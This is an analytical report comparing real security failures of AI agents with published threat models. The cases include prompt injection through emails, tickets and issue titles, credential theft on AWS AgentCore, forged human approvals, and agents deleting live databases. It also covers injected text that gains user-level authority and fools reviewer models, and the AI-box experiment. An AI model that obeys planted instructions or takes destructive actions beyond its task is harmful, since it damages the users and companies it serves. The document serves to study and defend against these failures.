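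The test agent used the employee's own connections, but workspace agents don't always use those of the person instructing them. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, an agent running in ChatGPT can use its current user's connections. In Slack, it generally uses shared connections or ones its builder set up, because Slack can't pause a task to authenticate each person. A colleague who messages the agent there may therefore act through the builder's access, even without permission to edit anything. Administrators can limit the apps and actions available to agents across the workspace, which would also limit what a forged agent could do.

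### A website that could control OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent that the tampered Cline release installed, takes commands through a gateway, a program on its owner's computer. The gateway trusted connections from the same computer, and Luz reports that any website the owner visited could reach it through the browser running there. The Oasis researchers guessed the gateway's password by repeated attempts, without setting off an alert, and took full control of the agent.

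Where the connection came from was weak evidence of who had made it, as with the familiar location in the Instagram case. The gateway should have rejected connections started by unknown websites and blocked repeated guesses. Anyone who controls the gateway can use everything the owner has connected to OpenClaw, which may include work messages and company systems. Luz writes that the developers responded quickly, and mentions no attacks outside the researchers' tests.

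### How the role set the damage on AWS

Each agent on AgentCore runs in its own small virtual machine. AWS delivers temporary credentials for the agent's role to that machine, and any code running there can read them. An intruder who runs code there can therefore do whatever the role allows.

BeyondTrust's researcher Sergio Garcia found a way to do this through the names of software packages. AgentCore's Code Interpreter is a sandbox where agents run code, and AWS supplies a helper function that installs packages there. The helper put the package's name into a command, so a specially written name could add a second command. The name might come from a user, a document the agent had read, or a list of packages in a stranger's repository (Mascellino, 2026, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*).

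AWS first checked names against an incomplete list of forbidden characters. It replaced the list with a stricter rule, but Garcia got past that too. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that the version AWS released in July 2026 also marks each name as plain text, so the machine no longer runs any part of it as a command. The automated job at Nx had the same kind of programming error and needed the same kind of fix.

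The intruder's commands stayed inside the sandbox, but the role's credentials were dangerous because they also worked outside it. A customer was exposed only if it used a vulnerable version, let outsiders influence the package names and had attached a role to the Code Interpreter. The role is optional there, and BeyondTrust recommends leaving it off when the code doesn't need AWS. Without a role, an intruder could get a temporary machine with no AWS credentials, but a broad role could give them access to many of the company's other systems.

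AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) describes the original flaw mainly as a way to fetch packages from an outsider's server or expose files, but BeyondTrust found that an attacker could use it to run commands directly. AWS acknowledges in *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) that the second flaw let an attacker run any command in the sandbox. AWS told customers to upgrade and to keep untrusted or model-generated names away from the helper. Neither bulletin mentions whether anyone had exploited the flaws. Mascellino reports that an intruder's activity could look legitimate in AWS's logs, so a customer might not notice it. BeyondTrust, which announced the findings on 28 September, sells software for controlling privileged access.

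### The default role

On 8 October Zenity Labs published a finding about the role that AWS attached to AgentCore agents by default. The researchers built a simple agent with a general tool for web requests. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they asked the agent in a chat to fetch its own credentials and send them to an outside server, and it did.

The default role covered AgentCore resources throughout the same AWS account and region, not just that agent's, so the researchers could download other agents' code, read private conversations and obtain stored keys for outside services. They also planted instructions in other agents' long-term memory, where the instructions would remain after the stolen credentials expired.

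Because Zenity built the test agent, the demonstration doesn't show how many public chatbots have a suitable tool or would comply with such a request. The role's permissions were broad regardless. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AgentCore's starter toolkit created similarly broad roles, which could download the program files of other agents and of unrelated software across the whole account.

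| Role attached | What stolen credentials allowed |
|---|---|
| None (possible for a Code Interpreter, but not for an ordinary agent) | Nothing, since there were none to steal |
| A role written for one agent | Only what that agent needed |
| AWS's default role, still in place on 22 June 2026 | Other agents' code, conversations, memory and stored keys in the same region |
| AWS's default role, as Zenity found it on 29 September 2026 | No calls to other agents, no private conversations and no access to AWS's store of secrets, with other rights narrower than before |

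### AWS's reply

An AWS spokesperson said that Zenity's research showed "expected and documented behavior". AWS received the report about the credentials in December 2025 and the report about the role in January 2026. In February it made the credentials harder to obtain from newly deployed agents and told Zenity that it was working on the cause. In April it closed the credentials report as "informative". It narrowed the default role between late June and late September, at least five months after Zenity reported it. These dates come from Zenity, which sells protection for AgentCore. There appear to be no public reports of an attack on a real customer.

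AWS has a good argument about the credentials, since programs on its ordinary virtual machines have obtained them in much the same way for years and an agent can't use AWS services without them. Anyone who gives a public chatbot a tool that can contact any address should expect strangers to try it on internal addresses.

The argument is weaker for the default role, because AWS wrote it. A customer who accepted the default hadn't decided that a public chatbot should be able to read the private conversations of internal agents. Documenting that access doesn't make it a sensible default, just as Railway's documentation didn't make immediate deletion a safe one. AWS later removed the most dangerous permissions, which suggests it also thought the role was broader than necessary.

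Narrowing the default role doesn't protect everyone, because BeyondTrust notes that customers often add permissions to it, and an intruder would get those as well. In December 2026 AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. These could make it easier to give each agent only the access it needs, but unless AWS makes separate identities the default, they would do little for customers who keep the default role.

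## Which security checks failed across the cases

AWS has narrowed its default role, but a narrower role would not have stopped Zenity's test agent from giving its credentials to a stranger. Most of the other cases also had more than one weak check. The table compares the cases at the five points where somebody could have stopped Dana's refund. "Absent" means the product lacked the check, "defeated" means the attack or accident got past it, and "sound" means it worked. A dash means the check had little bearing on the case.

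| Case | Identity of the requester | Authorisation of the call | Scope of the credential | Approval by a person | Sandbox | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta account recovery | Defeated | Absent | Sound | Absent | – | Yes, up to 20,225 accounts |
| ServiceNow impersonation | Defeated | Sound | Absent | Defeated | – | None known |
| ServiceNow hidden ticket text | Sound | Absent | Absent | Absent | – | None known |
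| Copilot in VS Code, Amp and Kiro | Sound | Absent | Absent | Defeated | Absent | None known |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Sound | Absent | Absent | Absent | Defeated | None known |
| GitHub MCP server | Sound | Absent | Absent | Unknown | – | None known |
| Azure DevOps MCP server | Sound | Absent | Absent | Unknown | – | None known |
| Cline's issue bot | Absent | Absent | Defeated | Defeated | Defeated | Yes, an unwanted agent in about 4,000 downloads |
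| PocketOS | Sound | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, a weekend of disruption |
| Replit | Sound | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes, live data deleted and later recovered |
| Google Dialogflow CX | Sound | Defeated | Sound | – | Absent | None known |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Defeated | Absent | Absent | Defeated | – | None known |
| AWS AgentCore default role | – | Absent | Absent | Absent | Defeated | None known |

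Some of these markings are debatable. Meta hasn't published enough to show whether its email comparison was missing or just faulty. The table counts Meta's credential as sound because a recovery tool must be able to reset any account. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) says the environment that Dialogflow's agents shared had "excessive privileges", but the credential Varonis obtained there could do very little. The harm at Meta may also be greater than the table suggests. TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) says the intruders most likely copied data from the accounts, though Meta's letter supports only the claim that they could have.

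The most common gap, shown in the second column, was that no code checked whether the specific action was allowed with the specific values given. This happened in eleven of the thirteen cases. In eight cases the product correctly identified the user, so a stronger login would not have helped. In ServiceNow's impersonation flaw, by contrast, the platform correctly checked what an administrator may do but misidentified the user as an administrator.

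### Bugs, outsiders' text and broad credentials

Several of the failures were ordinary software faults that programmers know how to repair: Meta's email comparison, ServiceNow's shared secret, Dialogflow's unprotected program and the package names in AWS's Code Interpreter.

Other failures depended on a model following instructions in an outsider's text, as in EchoLeak, the GitHub and Azure DevOps attacks, ServiceNow's hidden ticket, the coding assistants and Cline's bot. These failures have no equally complete fix. The ChatGPT link and the AgentCore test also needed a model to comply, but in both the model received the attacker's words as its user's request, so it would have obeyed even if it ignored every instruction in emails and web pages.

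PocketOS and Replit fit neither description, since nobody has found a bug in the agent or a planted instruction. Like most of the other cases, they involved a credential that allowed far more than the job required. Excess permissions rarely caused the initial problem, but they often determined how much damage it could do. In the ServiceNow case, an impostor could have done little harm if the agent had not been able to write to any table.

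Many of the checks failed because they interpreted text differently from the programs behind them. VS Code's guard missed some ways of writing a file's location, and AWS's first list of forbidden characters was incomplete. According to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), the security firm Adversa AI found this fault in the command filters of ten of eleven popular open-source agents. The filters looked for dangerous commands as written, but the shell rewrites parts of a command before running it. Only one agent, Continue, blocked every bypass Adversa tried.

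### Offering a tool and authorising a call

Missing authorisation may be so common partly because many developers build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code that runs the model's tool calls. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. In the June audit, Mellafe Zuvic looked for code that by default checks the actual values in a tool call before the call has any effect, and refuses the call if the check fails.

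None of the three frameworks checked whether a specific tool call should be allowed. All of them let a developer choose which tools to offer the model, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. Dana's shop could offer the refund tool and leave out one that deletes customers, but that doesn't determine whether a particular refund should go to a particular card, or for how much. In many cases the frameworks also check the form of the values, so they might reject a word where an amount should be, but a stranger's account number would pass this check because it has the right form.

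In the paper's example, a merchant's payment agent has a tool that changes the bank account into which the merchant's takings are paid. A compromised model proposes an attacker's account. LangChain checks that the tool exists and the value is well formed, then runs the call, so the next payout would go to the attacker. When Mellafe Zuvic sent the same call through ScopeGate, a gate between the model and the tools, ScopeGate blocked it because the account wasn't on the list of accounts the merchant had verified. The merchant's systems were simulated and the model's proposal was written in advance, so this tests the framework, not how easily an attacker could persuade a model.

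ScopeGate doesn't use a language model. It rejects any tool that the operator's policy doesn't list, then compares restricted values, such as a destination account, with the permitted ones. For payments, the amount must be a real number between zero and a ceiling. Some actions also need an idempotency key, a label that identifies repeated requests, so that a retry doesn't pay twice. ScopeGate rejects any call that fails a check or causes an error.

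The amount rule replaced a simpler check in an early prototype, which refused amounts above the ceiling. That check let through "not a number", a special value in computing that is never greater than any other value. Mellafe Zuvic's own tests found the mistake.

The policy has to come from somewhere the model can't influence. If the model wrote the list of verified accounts, the same email that led it to propose the attacker's account could also lead it to add that account to the list.

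ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks. In another test, a GLM-5.2 model played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, and none succeeded. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. These results are encouraging, but Mellafe Zuvic designed both the gate and the attacks, and ten calls are too few to show how often the gate would block legitimate calls in a real business. A gate that wrongly refused a fifth of legitimate calls would still allow ten in a row about one time in ten.

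The paper also summarises a companion test of how often 27 models attempt an unauthorised call when an injected instruction looks like part of the user's task. The twelve cheaper models did so 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the fifteen flagship models. Individual rates ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. Companies may well prefer cheaper models for high-volume work such as customer support, though the paper doesn't establish which models any company uses.

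A gate like this could have stopped Meta's reset links if the permitted addresses were those on file before the chat began, and it could have kept the Azure DevOps assistant out of another project's wiki. It would not have stopped ServiceNow's impostor, because administrators are permitted to create accounts. It would not have stopped EchoLeak either, because the data left in Copilot's answer and not in a tool call. The PocketOS case is harder to judge, because a gate checks only the calls that pass through it, and an agent with a shell and a stolen or forgotten token can contact the hosting company directly.

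The frameworks leave this check to the developer, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call the gap a vulnerability in them. That seems fair, because LangChain's makers can't know which bank accounts a merchant has verified. But a framework could refuse to run a payment tool until the developer supplies a rule for the check. Many customers will keep whatever the vendor gives them, as with AWS's default role.

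### An approval for a different action

Human approval can fail in the same way as authorisation if the software doesn't check which action the person approved. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, had this flaw. A developer can set a tool to wait for confirmation, and the person's answer then becomes an event in the session history, the record of what has happened in the conversation.

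According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), when ADK read such an answer, it didn't check that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the details in the answer matched the original tool call. Suppose a clerk at Dana's shop confirms a £20 refund. Someone who could insert events into the history might use this flaw to turn that into a £2,000 refund to another card, or to supply a confirmation for a refund that no clerk had seen.

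In the ServiceNow case, an impostor answered the approval prompt, and in the Copilot case, the attacker switched it off. In this case, the attacker forges the answer, so even a clerk who reads every prompt carefully offers no protection. The flaw also weakens a company's records, because a logged approval would show that someone or something had confirmed an action, but not that the confirmed action was the one that ran.

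Google rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and classified it as incorrect authorisation. Google's score is based on the attacker needing no account, but the attacker does need a way into the session history, and how hard that is depends on the product built with ADK. trackr.live's *CoreBreak* reports that Google released a corrected version on 16 July, about two weeks before the flaw became public, and that there was no public sign that anyone had exploited it.

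The fix is to tie each approval to one exact call and refuse the call if anything has changed. Nik Kale's proposed record of the user's request applies the same idea at an earlier stage.

### An experiment with cloud agents

The credential column raises the question of how much companies could gain by restricting the environment an agent runs in. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), a May study by a Microsoft employee, examines agents that run on cloud machines and inherit those machines' credentials and network access.

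Goel describes three typical arrangements, none of which requires a bug in the underlying systems. A coding agent needs a shell to run tests, but the same shell can read any password stored on the machine. A development agent runs in a sandbox but can start release pipelines that run outside it with production credentials, so the sandbox limits the agent much less than it appears to. An enterprise agent answers employees' questions using the company's own broad access, so employees can use it to get documents they couldn't open themselves.

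The experiment used one GPT-5.1 agent with five tools, for reading files, writing files, running commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. Goel ran each of four situations ten times without a safeguard and ten times with one, for a total of 80 runs.

| Risk | Safeguard | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it | Completed tasks, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a shell when file tools were enough | A list of permitted tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 and 6 |
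| Following instructions planted in a file | Filtering the content | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Reading secrets left on the machine | Removing the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Running a pipeline script that sends secrets out | Checking the script against a policy | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 |

Filtering the planted text was the least effective measure, and with so few runs the drop from nine to five could easily be chance. Goel explains that hostile instructions are hard to distinguish from legitimate text when they appear inside material the agent needs. Removing the shell or the secrets doesn't require making that distinction.

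"Unsafe" has a broad meaning here. In the first situation, no secret leaked in any run, and the agent's only fault was using a stronger tool than it needed. Failure was also easy in the two situations where all ten runs were unsafe, because the agent was working with untrusted commands or scripts and could reach the secrets. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration, not an estimate of how common these failures are in real deployments. It is reasonable evidence that simple restrictions can work, but the tasks were artificial, and a production agent often has a real use for the access that these safeguards removed.

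The study also compares measures that the experiment didn't test. For the enterprise agent, it recommends "on-behalf-of" credentials, which carry only the requesting employee's permissions, so an employee can't use the agent to reach forbidden documents. These credentials would do little against EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to read everything that leaked.

### What companies let their agents do

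A survey suggests that many companies have extended their agents' permissions faster than their ability to check them. Illumio, which sells software for limiting which systems can connect to one another, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The respondents came from ten markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October that 70% said their AI now decides or does things that needed a person's sign-off the year before, and only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

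The 70% figure may include companies that had handed over only one minor decision. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work, which better indicates how many accept serious risk. The audit figure depends on the question's wording. When Illumio asked more generally about visibility into what AI systems access, 84% said they had it.

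Respondents also chose their two main controls for AI. About a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, which ranked last, while instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top. Zorz finds this odd, because most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. The result is worrying because written rules achieved so little at PocketOS and Replit. However, respondents could choose only two controls, so some companies may define permissions carefully and still have ranked other controls higher. Illumio also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need firmer limits on access.

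*Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents hesitate to let AI act without human approval. This doesn't contradict Illumio's figures, because a manager can hesitate and still go ahead. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger survey of 3,600 decision-makers, in which over half said their AI could act on its own and 87% saw a gap in approval and control.

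### What stricter checks cost

Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that companies avoid setting limits because nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has made an agent useful. He said companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Townsend (2026) describes security chiefs facing the same problem with agents that already have too much access in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*.

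A rule that sends Instagram reset links only to addresses already on file would have stopped the thieves, but it would also shut out owners who have lost access to those addresses, and they are among the people who most need a recovery tool. Meta would have to give them a slower route with some other proof of identity. If a merchant changed banks, ScopeGate would refuse the new account until somebody verified it. Someone also has to write these policies and keep them current, and a mistake can block legitimate work or leave a security gap.

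Goel's experiment gives rough estimates of how some security checks affected task completion and time. With restricted tools, the agent completed one fewer task out of ten, a difference too small to mean much. Filtering planted text added about 54 minutes, mostly because the agent kept retrying around the missing content, though it's unclear from the paper whether this was for one run or all ten. Checking pipeline scripts shortened the work by about three and a half minutes because the agent explored less.

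Human approval is probably the check with the most drawbacks when used widely. It makes an agent wait, and frequent prompts lead people to approve without reading. A check in code can refuse a call without asking anyone, but a developer worried about blocking legitimate work may replace each refusal with a question to the user, which brings back the frequent prompts.

The easiest checks to add compare a tool call with information the company already has, such as the email address on an account, the logged-in customer's orders or the project under review. Companies have little excuse for leaving these out. A strict rule could make an assistant like Microsoft 365 Copilot much less useful, so a company may reasonably accept some risk of a leak. Accepting risk is harder to justify when an agent can delete a live database or pay a stranger, because one mistake may cost more than the agent saves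 in a year.

### Why public cases give no failure rate

Four of the thirteen cases in the table (31%) involved documented harm. That share is not a reliable estimate of how often such flaws cause harm, and it is an even worse guide to how often agents go wrong. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities for failure, and the public record omits most of both.

The public rarely hears about these products when they work safely. News outlets rarely report that a support assistant refused a thief or that an agent finished a routine job without touching the live database, and researchers tend to publish the attacks that worked, not the products that withstood them. If a thousand companies ran refund assistants and the press reported two with a missing check, the true number with that fault could be ten or five hundred.

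Many failures also go unreported. A company may repair a flaw quietly, or never discover it, because an agent misusing a valid credential looks much like an employee doing their job. In Illumio's survey, about half of the respondents couldn't audit every action, so their companies can't reliably count or report their own incidents.

The missing successes make these products look worse than they are, the missing incidents make them look better, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger. The selection also affects which faults appear in the table. An outside researcher can easily test whether a chatbot obeys a hidden instruction, but usually can't see a role with overly broad permissions inside a private company. Dramatic accidents reach the press when the victim posts about them, as Crane did, and many victims presumably prefer not to. The eleven absent checks in the second column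 therefore show that the fault recurs among published cases, but not how common it is among all products.

Surveys don't fill the gap, because their incident rates vary with what they count. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) takes its figure from the research firm EMA. Illumio's figure of 76% covers any AI-related security issue or warning sign. A press release carried by AAP, the Australian news agency, reports that 98% of organisations had a disruptive agent-related incident. That survey was supported by Rubrik, which sells data recovery, and covered more than 800 business decision-makers, all of whom already had agents in live use. All three figures count organisations that had at least one incident, so a company whose agents made one mistake in a million tool calls counts the same as one whose agents made a thousand.

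Controlled tests do have a known denominator. Adversa's ten out of eleven applies to the agents it selected, and Goel's results apply to one model in four artificial situations. Neither gives the rate for products in ordinary use. Measuring that rate would require vendors to publish how many tool calls their agents make and how many are later found unauthorised, or to let outsiders inspect a random sample of deployments.

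## How the cases compare with theoretical threat models

Without reliable failure rates, a company has to decide what to guard against partly by working out who might cause trouble and how. Security engineers call the result a threat model: a description of an adversary, what that adversary can already do, and what is likely to go wrong. Researchers published some of the best-known threat models for AI years before these cases, so the cases are a reasonable test of them.

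### Instructions planted by outsiders

Early research on attacks against language models mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described an attacker who never uses the product but leaves instructions in a web page, an email or a code repository for somebody else's model to read. They called this indirect prompt injection, though engineers now often drop the word "indirect".

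The threat model assumes only that the product reads text from sources outsiders can write to, and that the language model doesn't reliably separate data from instructions. Under these conditions, reading a stranger's text is much like running a stranger's program. Researchers demonstrated attacks of this kind on Bing's chat service, code-completion tools and test applications built with GPT-4.

"Not What You've Signed Up For" (2023) predicted six kinds of harm from indirect prompt injection: data theft, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated answers and loss of service. Under intrusion, it warned that models connected to a company's systems could give attackers "unauthorized privilege escalation", and that the risk would grow as products acted with less supervision. These predictions have held up well, although few products could do much when the paper was written. It also described an assistant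 that reads an attacker's email, collects the user's data and sends it out, which is roughly what EchoLeak and ShadowLeak did two years later.

Six of the thirteen cases compared so far needed planted text. The ChatGPT link is a seventh if the count includes what Greshake and colleagues call user-driven injection, in which the attacker gets the user to enter the text.

The other six cases, from Meta's account thefts to the deletions at PocketOS and Replit, needed no planted text.

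### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) made a narrower prediction about data theft. The adversary is again an outsider who plants text, and can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. Removing any one of these three features should prevent the theft. The rule is practical because a customer can check for the features without guessing how an attack would be worded.

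| Case | Did it need planted text? | Did it use all three parts of the trifecta? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta account recovery | No | No |
| ServiceNow impersonation | No | No |
| ServiceNow hidden ticket text | Yes | Yes, through a ticket the attacker could read |
| Copilot in VS Code, Amp and Kiro | Yes | Not necessarily, since the attacker could run commands |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Yes | Yes |
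| GitHub MCP server | Yes | Yes |
| Azure DevOps MCP server | Yes | Yes, through a comment the attacker could read |
| Cline's issue bot | Yes | Only partly, since its job held little private data |
| PocketOS | No | No |
| Replit | No | No |
| Google Dialogflow CX | No | No |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Yes, in a link the employee clicked | Yes |
| AWS AgentCore default role | No, the testers asked directly | Yes |

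The rule works only if "sending information out" includes writing it somewhere an attacker can read it. In the ServiceNow and Azure DevOps tests, the stolen text stayed inside the company's own system, in a ticket or comment that the attacker was allowed to open. An administrator who looked only for internet connections would have missed both leaks.

The Cline case shows a different limit of the rule. Cline's issue-sorting bot read text from strangers and could use the web, but its job held almost no private data, so someone applying the rule to that job alone might have considered it fairly safe. The damage came through a cache the bot shared with a more powerful job.

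None of the six cases that clearly involved the whole trifecta has a known victim, and all four cases with documented harm fall outside it. This doesn't make the trifecta harmless, because data theft with a valid credential may leave no obvious trace, whereas people notice at once when they lose an account or a database. But a company that used the trifecta as its only safety check would have missed the failures known to have hurt people. Willison doesn't offer it for that purpose. In August 2026 he distinguished prompt injection from agents accidentally doing damage, and wrote that he worried more about injection.

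He considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three parts to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, available since June 2026, uses fixed rules to limit ChatGPT's outbound network requests. Planted text can still distort an answer, but an attacker should have fewer ways to get data out. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the mode sacrifices some functionality and is meant for people at higher risk.

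The ability to send data out is hard to remove completely. Claude's web tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it also accepted links from pages it had already opened. A researcher used this gap to obtain a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic then closed it. Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, had a list of approved destinations that included Anthropic's file service. It did not check whose account would receive the data, so the data could go to an attacker's account on that service.

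### A formal definition of agent privilege escalation

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of privilege escalation on least privilege instead of a particular attack. It counts anything an agent does beyond the minimum that the user's task requires as escalation.

In their notation, q is the user's request and T_q is the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. An agent escalates if, at any step, it produces an action that is not in T_q. An action is either a tool call, including its argument values, or a message to another agent. When Dana asks for a refund on her kettle, T_q contains the lookup of her order and a refund of its price. A refund on a stranger's order is outside the set even though it uses the same tool.

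Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as exceeding what the task needs, rather than what the credential allows. The PocketOS deletion therefore counts as escalation, even though the token permitted it. The definition is very strict, because it also covers unnecessary but harmless lookups.

The formula works less well when the person making the request is the attacker. The thieves in the Meta case asked for a reset link to be sent to their own address, and sending it was the minimum that the request required. Under a literal reading of the formula, the case that affected the most people therefore involved no escalation. The same is true of the ServiceNow case, in which an impostor asked for a new administrator. Ji and colleagues include malicious users in their threat model, and their defence keeps different users' histories apart, but a product still needs a separate rule for what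 each user may request.

T_q comes from an "oracle", a theoretical device that always knows the right answer. No product has one, so a defence needs another way to decide which calls are excessive.

### What the proposed defence achieved

Ji and colleagues built a defence called SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, where a system enforces central rules that programs can't override. People label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the action is. They also record whether its results are trustworthy and whether they contain personal information. SEAgent tracks the flow of information in a graph, checks the graph against its rules before each tool call, and then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

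One SEAgent rule blocks a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity if unverified outside information has reached the agent. Another stops highly sensitive personal data from flowing to the email tool. The rules depend on where information came from, so SEAgent doesn't have to detect the wording of an attack.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.82% of the time against an earlier defence called IsolateGPT, and never against SEAgent. On an extended version of the InjecAgent benchmark, attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent between about 7% and 80% of the time, depending on the attack, and again never succeeded against SEAgent.

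These results are strong for planted text, but they don't cover the whole threat model. Ji and colleagues list confused deputy attacks and untrusted agents among the threats that SEAgent stopped completely, but they tested these only in a worked example about a smart lock. They ran no experiment with malicious users. They also switched off the labels and rules in their performance test with several agents, so that test shows little about how often SEAgent would obstruct legitimate cooperation between agents.

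In a test with one agent, SEAgent wrongly blocked no tasks that used one or two tools and about 5% of those that used three or more. That test left out the component that carries information from one request to the next. In a second test that included it, average correctness was 68%, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent, which Ji and colleagues call a modest difference. On tasks with two tools, however, correctness was 50% compared with 74%, a gap that would probably matter to a customer who relied on such tasks.

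SEAgent might have stopped several of the real attacks. A rule about unverified text could have kept ServiceNow's agents from copying the restricted ticket, or Cline's bot from running a stranger's command. EchoLeak would probably have got past both SEAgent and Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate, because they check only tool calls. SEAgent is also the more permissive of the two, because it allows any call that matches no rule.

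### Escalation without an adversary

Ji and colleagues assume that agents "do not escalate privileges unless prompted by external adversarial input". The PocketOS and Replit cases contradict this, since no outsider is known to have influenced either agent. The study by Yang and colleagues also contradicts it, because agents chose unnecessarily powerful tools during harmless simulated tasks.

Ji and colleagues adopt the assumption to limit the scope of their work and don't argue that it is true, but it affects what their defence checks for. As far as anyone knows, the PocketOS agent had read only the company's own files, which a developer would probably have labelled as trusted. Three of SEAgent's four published kinds of protection check for an untrusted source, and the fourth concerns private data sent by email. None of them would have matched, so SEAgent would have allowed the deletion by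 default. SEAgent's rule language appears to let a customer require a person to approve every such deletion, but the threat model gives customers no reason to add that rule.

The survey by Xu and colleagues accounts better for accidents. It divides threats into flaws inside the agent, attacks by outside adversaries, and problems that arise when an agent interacts with its surroundings. It counts poor decisions and faulty execution as flaws inside the agent, so it covers PocketOS's mistaken deletion. The account-wide token, which determined how much the mistake could destroy, is harder to classify because it was neither a flaw in the agent nor something an adversary did.

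### Text that gains rank

The attacks in *When Context Gets Root*, the August 2026 paper on instruction ranking, escalate the privileges of a piece of text. The paper uses the usual three levels, with the system prompt and similar standing instructions at the top, then the user's messages, then anything a tool returns.

A piece of text's original level is the one it has when it first enters the agent. The harness, the software around the model, assigns the text a level again each time it builds a new context for a later step. Escalation occurs when a later level is higher than the original, even if the text causes no harm.

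In this threat model, the adversary is an outsider who controls some of the files that the agent reads, and the language model need not make a mistake. The system lacks a record of where the text came from. When one agent passes work to another, for example, the second may receive it as though the user had written it.

The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode with 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a credential or deleting a database. Existing injection methods mostly failed, and achieved none of the goals on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. Once the injected text had the same authority as the user's instructions, the attacks achieved all 13 goals on all six products within ten attempts per goal. When the agents could act without review, the success rate per attempt ranged from about 32% on Claude Code to 100% on Codex.

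Three of the products can have a second model review each action, as Claude Code's auto mode does. The attacks also achieved every goal with this review in place. In one run, the reviewer classed an action as high risk but approved it because the user seemed to have requested it. Anthropic's classifier had made similar errors about whether the user had consented.

The model's own judgement still made some difference. Claude Code refused in all 13 cases where text at the highest level openly stated a harmful goal, while the other products complied in seven to 13 of them in the runs without review. When the harmful part was less visible, every product complied.

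These findings seem to conflict with the test that Anthropic commissioned, in which every injection attempt against auto mode failed. According to Willison, that test used Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, whereas the August paper used the older Opus 4.8. It is unclear whether the commissioned test included text that had moved to a higher privilege level. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but having the harness preserve the text's original label would be a more reliable fix.

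None of the thirteen cases is known to have depended on this kind of escalation. The Cline case came close, because the developers copied each issue's title straight into Claude's instructions. The title had a high rank from the start, so it didn't gain rank as the paper's definition requires, but the result was at least as good for an attacker.

### The AI-box experiment

Some AI safety researchers have worried that the AI itself could be the adversary. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tested the common reassurance that people could seal a dangerous AI inside a computer, talk to it only through text, and release it once they were convinced it was safe. He argued that an AI much more intelligent than a human would persuade them to let it out.

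Yudkowsky played the AI in a private text chat, and another person played a gatekeeper who was determined to keep it confined. They had to talk for at least two hours. He did this with two gatekeepers in the same year. Both let him out, and he has refused to reveal how he did it. Two conversations with secret transcripts can't establish much, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

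The threat model assumes that the AI starts with no access and that one person has the authority to grant it. The rules Yudkowsky wrote after the second test require the gatekeeper to release the AI voluntarily, so the AI can win only by persuasion, not by a trick. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if security were lax, a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a phone, but he excludes this case because it isn't the claim under dispute.

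The products in these cases had their access from the start, because somebody had granted it to make them useful. Replit's agent had write access to live data before Lemkin declared a code freeze, and Meta's recovery system could reset accounts before the first thief started a chat. Nobody had to persuade a gatekeeper, so the cases are closer to the excluded janitor than to the determined gatekeeper.

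The rules also say that it doesn't count as a release if the gatekeeper gives the AI a supposedly input-only internet connection that can request any web address. Yudkowsky adds that a real AI could obviously use such a connection to get loose. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both sent data out through ordinary requests for web addresses, although an outside attacker was directing the model.

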